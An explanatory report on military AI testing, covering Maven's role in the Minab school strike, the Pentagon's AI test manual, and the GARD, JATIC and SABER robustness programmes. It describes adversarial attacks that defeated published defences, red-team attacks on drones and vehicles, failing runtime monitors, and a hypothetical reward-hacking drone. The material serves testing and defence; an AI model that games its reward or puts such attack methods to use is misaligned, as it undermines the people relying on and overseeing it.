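In July, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

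Other checks were optional. Commanders can request target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a dying career field and said he could barely find people for it in 2017.

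The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists did not review the site either. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut their number by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Their reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. The Los Angeles Times adds that a review might not have raised questions about the school.

No published account shows that a vision model labelled the school a naval base or that a language model invented a target. The wrong classification was in the database before Maven received it, so the strike is not a known case of brittleness.

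The investigators' complaint about AI concerns its users. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information, and officials do not know why they expected this. Palantir denied responsibility for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said nothing showed that its software had failed. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is chiefly responsible for data quality, but said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contract states.

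This is hard to reconcile with CNN's report. If the platform displayed warnings and commanders bypassed them, missing alerts were not the problem. The alerts may have appeared in one system while staff relied on another, or senior officers may have dismissed them before the list reached the staff who trusted Maven. Only the full report could show which happened.

Albergotti argues that people were to blame and that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or an internet search would have revealed the school. Software could run such a search, and Maven already contained a language model, but it seems nobody had given it that task. Blaming only people also ignores the software's speed, which let a small staff process more targets than they could check.

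United Nations investigators concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime and that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the report and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

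### What a test could have caught

Some of Maven's failures were foreseeable. Ukraine has snow every winter, and anyone planning to use a model in the Philippines could have collected video of people in front of jungle. A test on a few hundred labelled images from each place would have revealed a fall from 70 to 30 per cent before troops relied on the model. Tanks without turrets were harder to foresee, though wrecked vehicles are common in war.

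A test of the human-machine team might have helped at Minab, but a test of the vision models would not have. Testers could have put 1,000 sites into the system, including 20 with records they knew were out of date, and asked Centcom's staff to process them at the speed planned for the first day of the war. If five of the 20 had reached the commander as approved targets, leaders would have known that outdated records were getting through. Repeating the exercise with more time would have shown how much of the failure was due to haste. Interviews afterwards could have revealed that staff believed Maven was checking the age of the data.

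The result would have applied only to the staff who took part. A unit that passed with ten civilian-harm specialists would need a new test after losing nine of them, even if the software had not changed. Maven's software was also changing. The office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, or USD(R&E), advises continuing to test machine-learning systems after fielding, because their makers design them to keep evolving.

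### Why monitoring in use is difficult

On a test range, someone has already labelled the images. In the field, a false detection is found only if somebody checks it, and a missed vehicle may never be noticed. Monitors can still record how old each target's data is, how long a reviewer spends on it and how often reviewers reject the software's suggestion. These numbers are hard to interpret on their own, because a 99 per cent acceptance rate could mean that the model is excellent or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

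A second team could recheck a random sample. Suppose ten of the day's 1,000 targets are based on outdated records and the team has time to check 50. It has only about a 40 per cent chance of finding any of the ten. Random sampling can estimate an error rate over several weeks, but it is a poor way to protect a particular school. Rechecking the oldest records first would work better, and is possible if someone acts on warnings like those CNN's sources described.

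The richest evidence comes after a strike, when the military normally assesses the damage in three stages. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. According to Cohen's sources, the first two stages were complete within a week of the Minab strike and pointed to American responsibility, but by early July nobody had ordered the third. Centcom also restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although the sources thought the interviews could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes avoid similar mistakes. But a US official told CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time.

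The investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April. By mid-October, top Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

Palantir has meanwhile changed Maven so that it can re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies, but its miss rate is not public. That rate matters because staff who expected Maven to catch stale data before it had this feature will probably rely on it more now. Testers could measure the rate by planting records they know to be wrong.

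## The Pentagon's 2024 manual and how a trained model is tested

In December 2024 the Department of Defense set out its procedure for testing AI in Manual 5000.101, which the operational test office wrote for the services' test agencies. Testers examine the data, then the trained model on its own, then the model inside its system, and finally the system with its operators. A test of Centcom's staff with planted out-of-date records, which might have exposed the weakness behind the Minab strike, would come late in this sequence. The manual mainly covers supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples that people have labelled. It gives no sample sizes, so testers must work them out for each system with ordinary statistics.

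A hypothetical model finds mobile rocket launchers in video from a small drone. Its developers have several thousand labelled images, most of them from summer flights over desert.

### Four sets of data

The Department of Defense manual divides the data for such a model into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Where it comes from | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | To fit the model | Real or synthetic examples | Developers and testers |
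| Validation | To check progress and tune the model's settings | The same population as the training data | Developers and testers |
| Test | To measure the model once training is complete | Possibly the same population again | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | To judge how the model will perform in operations | Realistic scenarios, including new conditions | Testers only |

Developers use the validation set to tune hyperparameters, which are settings the model does not learn, such as the number of layers in a neural network. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set so that both measure the model in the same way. Developers typically create it by setting aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data, according to the Department of Defense guidebook of February 2025. If they pick the test images at random from the desert flights, a high score shows only that the model works on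 desert flights.

The independent test set must have no items in common with the other three sets, and it must mix familiar examples with out-of-distribution ones. It may also contain faulty inputs. For the launcher model, testers might include desert images, snowy images and some that a drone took through a dirty lens. They need the familiar desert images for comparison. If the model finds 40 per cent of the launchers in snowy images, the problem could be snow, or the model could be poor everywhere. A score of 80 per cent on new desert images would rule out the second explanation.

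Testers withhold this set because developers who can see it will fit the model to it, even if they don't mean to cheat. Suppose they train 20 versions of the model, each of which would find 60 per cent of launchers in the long run, and test them all on the same 369 launchers. The best of the 20 will typically score about 65 per cent by luck. If the developers submit that version, the extra five points will disappear on new images. The effect is smaller when the versions tend to make the same mistakes, but it grows with the number of attempts.

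Developers are not shown the test data, but the Department of Defense manual requires the programme manager to give testers access to the developers' data, trained models and training methods. It tells test agencies to get these terms into the contract. Testers need the training data to check whether it overlaps with the test data. The programme manager and the test agency together appoint a "trusted agent", who helps to build and maintain the test data.

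Two video frames taken a second apart are different files, but a model that has trained on one has practically seen the other, so checking for identical items is not enough. Testers can avoid this problem by assigning whole flights or locations, instead of single frames, to one set or another. In CDAO's 2024 test frameworks, which the Department of Defense guidebook summarises, duplicates and labelling errors are removed before the data is split. Label errors matter as much as overlap because a perfect model will score only 95 per cent if 5 per cent of the labels in the test set are wrong.

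It is harder to decide how different the test data should be from the training data. The guidebook warns that testers learn little about how the model performs in new conditions if the two are too similar, while data that are too different may make the model fail without teaching testers much. For example, they would learn little from pictures of launchers on the seabed. Researchers are still developing measures of similarity, and the guidebook expects testers to rely on expert judgement, until test results come in, about whether the data match the place where troops will use the system.

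### From the model to its operators

Testing the model alone is the cheapest stage because it needs only a computer and labelled images. The Department of Defense manual requires this stage but leaves testers some choice over its content, which "may include" checks for bias, instability and resistance to attack. The manual lists compulsory parts for the later tests of the model inside its system.

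A good result at this stage can mislead if developers trained the model towards the wrong goal. The Department of Defense guidebook gives the example of a chemical-weapons alarm that samples the air. If the contract rewards only the detection of attacks, training will push the model to avoid missing one with little regard for false alarms, which will rise. If the alarm took a sample every minute and one clean sample in 100 set it off, soldiers would have to put on their masks about 14 times a day and would soon ignore it. The guidebook advises testers to find out exactly what score the developers are trying to maximise and compare it with what commanders want. It cautions against relying on general-purpose scores such as F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight, because the two are equally important in few missions.

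Metrics also need revision during development. CDAO's frameworks have developers choose performance metrics before they train the model, and advise testers to set new metrics and criteria at each step as engineers integrate the model into the larger system. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that if engineers later change the model deliberately, both the datasets and the system's metrics may need updating. Updating the metrics is sensible, but it makes versions harder to compare. Testers who switch from recall to precision, for example, should also score the old version on precision so they can tell whether the model has improved.

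Errors can accumulate across the models in a system. The manual says many systems are likely to contain several models, each with its own training data, and requires testers to consider their combined result. Suppose one model finds 80 per cent of launchers and passes each detection to a second, which identifies 90 per cent of them correctly. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the system correctly reports 72 per cent of launchers (0.8 × 0.9), which testers would not see from either model's score alone.

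CDAO recommends adding AI components one at a time and testing after each addition, as the Department of Defense guidebook describes. The rest of the system should be stable beforehand, and the component should already have passed its own tests. Otherwise engineers who see a fault cannot easily tell whether the camera, the data link or the model caused it. CDAO also says a dirty camera lens or a new lightweight part could make a brittle component less effective.

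The guidebook also describes a safeguard called runtime assurance, for models that do well on average but occasionally fail badly. Engineers install the learned model beside a simpler, more dependable one, and a monitor selects which to use at each moment. An uncrewed lorry might follow a learned steering model on ordinary roads, then switch to a fixed rule that slows it to a halt when the camera image looks unlike the training data. Testers must also check that the monitor detects trouble in time, that the switch is fast and reliable, and that the lorry is safe under the simpler rule. The monitor may be the weakest part, because Li and colleagues found that common measures of uncertainty failed to flag most unfamiliar images.

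Testing with operators comes last. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly. Testers also measure response time and how easy the system is to use.

CDAO divides the human side into 13 topics, including workload, training, awareness of the system's limits and trust. Users' trust is well calibrated when they rely on a system as much as its performance justifies. Testers could measure this by recording which alerts a crew accepts. If 67 per cent of a detector's alerts are correct in clear weather and 43 per cent in fog, but the crew accepts nine in ten in both, the crew has not adjusted to the fog, even if its members say in a questionnaire that they have. CDAO wants testers to use ordinary troops in such trials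 rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, who know the system too well. It concedes that some of the 13 topics, including how well a system's explanations help its users, have no ready-made measurements.

Any serious fault can send the work back to the beginning. For example, if crews cannot cope with the false alarms, engineers may retrain the model, and testers must then repeat at least some of the earlier stages. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that conventional project schedules suit machine learning poorly because they assume each task happens once.

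### How many trials, in how many conditions

Suppose testers expect the launcher model to find about 60 per cent of launchers, and want their result to be within 5 percentage points of the true figure with 95 per cent confidence. Each launcher is a trial with two possible outcomes, found or missed. The variance of such a trial is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The standard error of the measured share is the square root of 0.24/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and about 95 per cent of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Setting 1.96 standard errors equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives:

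*n* = 1.96² × 0.24 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 369

Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as many trials, or nearly 1,500. Each trial is one launcher, so if only one image in ten contains a launcher, testers need about 3,700 images even for the 5-point margin.

One score for one set of conditions takes 369 trials. Suppose the model's performance might depend on five conditions with three levels each: the ground (sand, forest or snow), the weather (clear, haze or rain), the light (midday, dusk or night), the camera angle (oblique, steep or overhead) and the drone's height (low, medium or high). These make 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 243, combinations. Testing them all would take 89,667 trials, and no army has that many varied pictures of an enemy's launchers.

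Combinatorial testing, one of three techniques the Department of Defense manual gives as examples of advanced methods, systematically covers interactions between conditions. In practice, testers often cover only interactions within small groups of conditions. In a pairwise design, every level of each condition appears at least once with every level of each other condition. Five conditions with three levels each form ten pairs of conditions, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 90. A single test over snow, in clear weather, at dusk, from overhead and at low height covers ten of these combinations. A well-chosen set of 11 tests can cover all 90.

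| Design | Combinations tested | Trials, at 369 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 243 | 89,667 |
| Every group of three conditions | 33 | 12,177 |
| Every pair of conditions | 11 | 4,059 |

The pairwise design cuts the number of trials by 95 per cent, but it can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Suppose the model recognises launchers from above mainly by their shadows. At dusk the shadows are faint, but on sand the dark hull still stands out. A white-painted launcher on snow at dusk, seen from overhead, has neither a clear shadow nor any contrast, so the model misses it. The pairwise design is certain to include snow with dusk, dusk with overhead, and snow with overhead, but these pairs may occur in three separate tests, all of which the model passes. The 11 tests can cover at most 110 of the 270 possible groups of three levels, which leaves at least 160 untested.

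Pairwise tests also don't show what caused a failure, so testers have to follow up by changing one condition at a time. They would have had to do the same with the Air Force's missile program.

If images are easy to get, testers may do better to include every combination, with only a few images of each. Ten launchers in each of the 243 combinations makes 2,430 trials, fewer than the pairwise design needs. Ten trials are too few to estimate performance in a single combination reliably, but 810 of the launchers are on snow, enough to estimate average performance on snow to within about 3 points. The margin is about 6 points for the 270 launchers on snow at dusk, and about 10 for the 90 on snow at dusk seen from overhead. A drop from 60 to 10 per cent would be obvious even with 90 trials. These averages give every combination equal weight, so testers would have to reweight them for a region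 where it rarely snows.

Counting combinations also helps testers compare two datasets. If the training images contain only 60 of the 90 pairs, testers know which 30 are missing and can test those. The Department of Defense guidebook mentions a measure of this kind, set difference combinatorial coverage, though it classes such measures as current research. The manual includes a similar check, in which testers judge whether a dataset contains the feature interactions that occur in the field.

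The guidebook warns that all these designs, even when well planned, can miss "failure modes lurking between the design points of a traditional test plan", because a learned model's performance may change abruptly between the conditions tested. It therefore recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Planned experiments can estimate the average. To find the worst cases, testers need a search in which they use each result to choose the next input, as in adversarial testing. Mathematicians can sometimes also calculate a bound on a trained model's worst error.

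### Tests without an answer key

Labelled images are expensive, and differential testing can reduce the number that testers need. Testers give the same inputs to two similar programs and treat any disagreement as a sign of a fault. For the launcher model, they could run 10,000 unlabelled drone images through the original version on a server and the compressed version on the drone's computer. If the two disagree on 300, analysts need to check only those 300 to see whether compression introduced errors.

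The method cannot detect mistakes that both versions make. Both were trained on the same desert images, so both may miss the same launcher in snow, and the comparison would show no difference. A model from another company, trained on different data, would make a better comparison, though it might make the same mistakes if pictures of the enemy's launchers are scarce.

The Department of Defense guidebook also describes a related technique, metamorphic testing, which needs only one model. Testers change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, a mirror image of a scene should contain as many launchers as the original. If the model finds two launchers in one image and none in the other, testers know, without labelling either image, that it has made at least one error.

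In fuzz testing, testers feed a system random and unexpected inputs. They might send the drone's software half a video frame, a frame of pure noise, a negative altitude or a time stamp from 1970. If the program crashes, engineers have found an ordinary software bug. It might instead keep running and report a launcher in the noise with 95 per cent confidence, a failure that is harder to notice in the field. Fuzzing is fast because a computer can generate millions of inputs, and it is a good way to find out whether a broken data link could produce false targets. But random noise looks nothing like a forest in winter, so fuzzing is a poor way to estimate how often the model will miss real targets.

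### What 299 successes prove

Suppose testers care most about a dangerous error, such as labelling an ambulance as a launcher. They show the model 299 varied pictures of ambulances, and it makes no mistakes. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it were 1 per cent, the chance of 299 correct answers in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5 per cent. Testers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but not that it is much lower.

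One mistake in 100 may be far too many. If the system encounters 2,000 ambulances over a campaign, an error rate just below 1 per cent means it would mislabel nearly 20 of them. To support a rate below one in 1,000, testers would need the system to label about 3,000 ambulances without a mistake. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a test of 299 ambulances has about a 74 per cent chance of finding no mistakes.

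Testers who see one mistake need 473 trials in total, with no second mistake, to make the same claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent. They should choose the number of trials in advance, because anyone who keeps adding trials until the result looks good enough will eventually get a good result by luck.

The claim also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If testers photographed all 299 ambulances in daylight, the result does not show how well the model works at night. This is one reason the Department of Defense manual discusses simulation, which can supply rare or dangerous conditions that testers could not stage with real vehicles. The manual also requires testers to check the simulator, particularly how faithfully it represents the system and its surroundings, because even a thousand successes in a simulator that renders snow poorly are weak evidence of how the system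 will perform in real snow.

### Making an assurance case

Testers cannot afford enough trials to cover every condition, and engineers may change the model soon after the test. The Department of Defense guidebook concludes that testers need a wider range of evidence, with arguments for why it should hold for conditions and versions they did not test. An assurance case sets out this evidence and these arguments in writing. It divides a claim about the system into parts and attaches evidence to each.

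The claim might be that the detector finds at least 70 per cent of launchers in daylight over desert.

| Part of the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector found enough launchers | It found 280 of 369 in the independent test, or 76 per cent, give or take about 4 points | Many images of the same few launchers |
| The test resembled the place of use | Recent flights there show similar ground, light and camera angles | A change of season, or a new type of launcher |
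| The drone carries the version that testers examined | The drone and the test server give the same outputs on the same images | A software update |
| Crews will use it only in daylight over desert | The software turns the detector off at night, and crews have trained on its limits | A commander who overrides the restriction |

The 76 per cent score supports the claim only if the other three parts hold. The table also shows what testers must redo after a change. If engineers retrain the model, testers must redo the first and third parts, but the comparison with recent flights still stands. If the unit moves to a forest, testers must start again with new images, even though the software is unchanged.

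According to the Department of Defense guidebook's summary, CDAO advises building the assurance case from integration test results and keeping it up to date. It also suggests using assurance cases to work out which failures are possible, since a handful of test points cannot predict how an AI system will perform under other conditions. The method's weakness is that a well-written case can persuade people without being true. The team that writes it usually wants approval and may leave out an objection an outsider would raise, so someone other than the developer should try to fill in the right-hand column.

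### What the manual leaves out

The Department of Defense manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. The department intends to update it when test procedures for them mature. The manual covers AI like Maven's vision models, but not the language models that summarise Maven's documents and help to rank targets. General rules on operational testing still apply to a system that contains such a language model, but the detailed procedures for testing data and models do not apply to the language model itself.

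The four datasets are poorly suited to testing generative AI. Testers can record in advance whether a picture contains a launcher, but no single summary of an intelligence report is the correct answer, and two good ones may have almost no sentences in common. Users also give language models tasks the models weren't trained for. The Department of Defense guidebook says testers may have to find out which tasks a model does reliably, as well as measure how well it does a specified task. In February 2025 it described the testing of generative AI as still in its infancy. CDAO has tested language models by other means, including a red-teaming pilot on medical uses.

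Models trained by reinforcement learning are difficult to test for different reasons. They learn by trial and error to make a series of choices, and developers reward them according to the final result. If a drone learns to slip past air defences this way, testers have no answer key to check whether its third turn was correct. Each turn changes what the drone meets next, so testers need a simulator or a test range instead of a fixed set of images. They must also look for reward hacking, in which the model earns its reward without doing the job. A drone that earns points for every minute it goes undetected might learn to fly away from the target.

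The Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), a companion volume on autonomous systems, followed in September. Autonomy and AI overlap but are not the same, because a machine can act independently by following rules that engineers wrote by hand.

The manual may soon change. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the operational test office (DOT&E) promised to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, signed the introduction. A new director, Amy Henninger, took office on 23 March 2026, a week after DOT&E submitted the report to Congress, so the overhaul is now her decision.

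The department does not appear to have announced a revision, general waiver or withdrawal of the manual. In July 2026 the office's web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still listed it with no note of a change. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no change to the manual's parent instruction up to April. Exceptions for single programmes are harder to trace because the department need not publish them. The manual lets the director approve such exceptions for systems under the office's oversight. The defence act of December 2025 also restricts what the director can demand of new software programmes, and GAO found that the office has less capacity to oversee tests since its staff cuts. The manual could therefore remain in force while fewer programmes follow it.

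The office's plans could also affect the independent test set. DOT&E wants to reduce, "if not eliminate", the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Pooling results would save money, because a single estimate that needs 369 trials could use 200 from the contractor and 169 from the test agency. But the contractor may run its trials on images it also used to tune the model, and any test images it sees while training continues are no longer independent. Testers can pool flight and simulation results and still keep their reserved images to themselves, if the new manual continues to require it.

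## Tests with degraded and hostile inputs: GARD, SABER and JATIC

Testers who cannot collect enough images from the field can create new conditions by degrading the images they have, as Lohn did with his ImageNet photographs. If they add haze in steps and plot the model's accuracy against the amount of haze, they get a robustness curve. They can do the same with blur, darkness or lower resolution, and with camera angle if they can fly the drone or simulate the scene. A sudden drop in the curve is a sign of brittleness. If accuracy falls gradually, a commander can choose a point at which to stop relying on the model.

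Another kind of test assumes an opponent. Testers limit how much an image may change, then search within that limit for a change that makes the model err. Without the limit, they could turn a picture of a tank into a picture of a bus, and a model that answered "bus" would be right.

A common rule lets the brightness of each pixel change by at most a small amount, ε (epsilon). Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested several models at ε = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between black and white. A model's robust accuracy at a given ε is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every permitted change:

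Robust accuracy(ε) = (1/*n*) × the number of images *i* for which *f*(*x*ᵢ + δ) = *y*ᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here *n* is the number of images, *f* is the model, *x*ᵢ is an image, *y*ᵢ is its correct label, δ is the change to the image, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. Suppose testers run both tests on 1,000 images of launchers and lorries and get these invented results.

| Largest change to any pixel, in steps | Accuracy in haze | Robust accuracy |
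|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 52% |
| 8 | 89% | 3% |
| 64 | 71% | Not tested |
| 128 | 38% | Not tested |

Haze of eight steps is barely visible and lowers the model's accuracy by one point, but a search limited to changes of the same size finds one that causes an error on nearly every image. Haze is one of the changes the search may try, so robust accuracy can never be higher than accuracy in haze of the same strength. The testers limit the search to eight steps because at 64 it could begin to change what the picture shows.

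The gap is so wide because haze does not depend on the model. A simple model might add up 10,000 pixels, counting half as evidence for "launcher" and half as evidence against. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by one step mostly cancels out, typically shifting the total by about 100, the square root of 10,000. An opponent who knew how the model counted each pixel could make every change push the total in the same direction, shifting it by 10,000. Real networks are more complicated, but tiny changes can add up in them similarly.

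Robust accuracy is also harder to measure, since nobody can try every permitted change. Finding an error proves that the model can fail on that image, but a poor search may miss errors, so the measured figure is an upper limit. Testers should also combine their attacks image by image, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends. If one attack fools the model on 40 images out of 100 and another fools it on a different 40, each leaves an accuracy of 60 per cent, but an opponent who can use either attack on each image reduces it to 20 per cent.

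### GARD and the defences that failed

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, began a programme on such attacks in 2019 called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). It planned to wind the programme down in the 2024 fiscal year. At the start, DARPA (2019) said that existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks. A programme description quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" because defences seemed harder to design than attacks. DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's aims as a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and tests based on realistic scenarios.

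In December 2021 GARD released its evaluation tools to the public. Armory, a virtual testbed, runs repeatable tests of defences against known attacks. It draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library that predates GARD. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers study printed patches that mislead object detectors in real scenes. Google Research contributed "test dummies", defences with known faults for testers to practise on. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, compared this openness to cryptography, where methods improve because outsiders are free to attack them.

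The defences turned out to be brittle. DARPA (2021) reported that researchers often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks, then found that it failed when an attack changed slightly. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and defeated all of them at least partly. It is unclear whether GARD funded their work. Nearly all the designers had already tried adaptive attacks, which a tester tailors to a particular defence, but had not tailored them well enough. Twelve of the thirteen design teams accepted the results, and the other did not reply.

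One of the thirteen defences blended each image with others before classifying it. Its designers reported about 57 per cent accuracy under their own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 44 per cent, barely above the 42.5 per cent that the same model scored without the defence.

The pattern continued after GARD's main years. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a defence that combines a model's outputs at several image resolutions. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the defended model classified 89 per cent correctly with no attack and 62 per cent under a widely used package of automated attacks. Stronger attacks reduced that to 11 per cent. With only 100 test images, the 11 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, which is far too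 small to explain the fall. The defence had made errors harder for the standard attacks to find but had not removed them.

Zhang and colleagues also checked the original test by altering the model so that every image had a known weakness nearby, then running the designers' attack on it. A sound attack would have found a weakness for every image, but this one found weaknesses for 60 per cent of them. The check resembles planting outdated records in Maven to see whether staff notice them, and testers could use it on any software meant to find a model's faults.

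Faulty attack software can also make a defence look weaker than it is. This happened in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' study, where a bug let the attack change images by up to ten times the permitted amount. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program.

A few methods have held up better. Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training data, and certification calculates a guaranteed minimum for robust accuracy instead of searching for errors. Randomised smoothing takes a vote over perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each image, which would be a heavy load for a drone's small computer. Robust models also tend to be less accurate on ordinary images, and a robot that refused every command would resist nearly all attacks but be useless. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered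 Embodied Agents* (2026) therefore advises testers to report how much a defence impairs normal use, including through false alarms and delay.

Matt Turek, a deputy office director at DARPA, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of its tools to CDAO, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*. The article gives no measurements of those defences. GARD's evaluation tools will probably stay useful for longer than its defences, since testers can use them on defences invented after the programme ended.

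### JATIC, a shared set of test software

CDAO was already building its own software for testers, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). In November 2022 it asked companies for prototypes that could test image classifiers and object detectors, as Bennet (2022) reported in *DOD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*. Until then, defence programmes had mostly written their own test tools, with little assurance that the tools would work together, according to Kitware's *CDAO JATIC*. Kitware, a software company, makes two of JATIC's components, so it is not an independent source.

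The first is the Natural Robustness Toolkit, which measures how a model performs in new conditions, so it suits the haze test above. Kitware's other component, the Explainable AI Toolkit, helps testers examine a model's behaviour, partly by marking the areas of an image that most affected the output. If the marks for a picture of a tank fell mainly on the sand around it, testers would have reason to try the model on tanks in a forest.

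IBM worked with JATIC to build a third component, the Hardened Extension of ART (HEART), which measures performance under deliberate attack. DATAWorks' *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes it as a version of the toolbox GARD used, adapted to military uses such as drones and surveillance. A tester could in principle run the same detector through all three components and find that it works in haze, relies on the background and fails under attack.

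Like CDAO's written frameworks, JATIC is meant for testers with no AI background. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) describes the aim as an "80-90% solution". CDAO wants the software to be available across the Department of Defense but doesn't appear to have published how many programmes use it. The operational test office (DOT&E) has pointed testers to GARD's tools on its website but does not report there what anyone found with them.

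Software for non-specialists suits tests with haze and blur, where the main decision is which conditions to include. Artificial haze may still differ from real haze, and Roschewitz and colleagues found that results on artificially corrupted images do not always carry over. Tests with hostile inputs are harder for a beginner to run. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes passing the standard attacks as necessary but not sufficient.

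Errors found by running HEART on its ordinary settings are firm evidence that a model is vulnerable. A good score is weaker evidence that it is robust, particularly if the contractor has added a defence, so a tester who gets one should consult a specialist. Standard attacks are usually strong enough to expose a model with no special defence, so testers should still be able to tell when a contractor has done nothing to protect it.

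### Whether laboratory attacks matter in the field

Many practitioners doubt that this research matters much outside a laboratory. *Ares* (2022) found them largely unconvinced by it. The research mostly assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the model and its defences, but an enemy is unlikely to have a drone's software, and even less likely to be able to edit the images between its camera and its computer. A painted pattern also has to work at different distances, in changing light and through a dirty lens.

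The rest of the system may also compensate for the error. Suppose a patch hides a lorry from a detector in 60 per cent of video frames, and the drone reports a target if it detects one in at least three frames out of ten. If errors in different frames are unrelated, the drone still reports the lorry on 83 per cent of passes. A laboratory that tested single frames would report a 60 per cent success rate for the attack, but the patch would prevent the drone from reporting the lorry on only 17 per cent of passes. Errors in neighbouring frames are usually related, though, so the drone would miss the lorry more often than that.

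Physical deception works in some conditions. In a much-cited experiment, stickers on a stop sign made a driving program read it as a 45 mph speed limit, as Reim (2020) recounts in *US Air Force grapples with vexing problem of AI spoofing*. Researchers created APRICOT to study printed patches in real scenes. DARPA partly funded *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) under GARD. Turek has described the possibility that a sticker could make a model mistake a tank for a school bus, but he did not cite a test.

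Some laboratory conditions favour the attacker, such as full access to the model, but others restrict the attacker, which the objection overlooks. The usual limit on pixel changes allows only alterations that a person would hardly notice, whereas soldiers can hide a tank under netting. Draper described camouflage as an attempt to spoof human vision, and expected armies to try to spoof machine vision too. An opponent could also interfere with the sensors or the training data, which a test on finished images does not cover. Low robust accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how often a weapon will fail in battle, and the true failure rate could be higher or lower than in the test.

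In *SABER*, a page on the programme that followed GARD, DARPA describes the usual tests as having "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield. It acknowledges that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to military systems in use remained largely unknown. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, published in August 2026, still recommends testing in stages, from digital images to real sensors and then to a moving robot, with safety cages and an independent emergency stop.

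### SABER's field exercises

SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness, is meant to supply the missing field evidence. DARPA announced it in March 2025 as a 24-month programme to build a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would. The programme covers autonomous ground vehicles and drones that forces could deploy within one to three years, but not language models.

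Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers have been "overly focused on the model". His red team may also attack the sensors, the data and the links between them, as long as the aim is to disrupt the AI. The team will try these attacks with different amounts of inside knowledge, from full access to almost none. This comparison is relevant to the complaint that laboratory attackers know everything about their target. If an attack works only with full access, protecting the software may matter more than retraining the model.

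The programme has two exercises of nine months each, the first with a ground vehicle and the second with a drone. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets simple measures of harm. For the vehicle it is the loss of average speed, and for the drone it is how often the mission fails. He also defines a score for the red team:

*R* = 1 ÷ (θ<sub>P</sub>*P* + θ<sub>T</sub>*T* + θ<sub>C</sub>*C*)

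For the vehicle, *P* is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the three weights θ add up to one. The goal is for *R* to be 40 per cent higher in the last experiment of each exercise than in the first.

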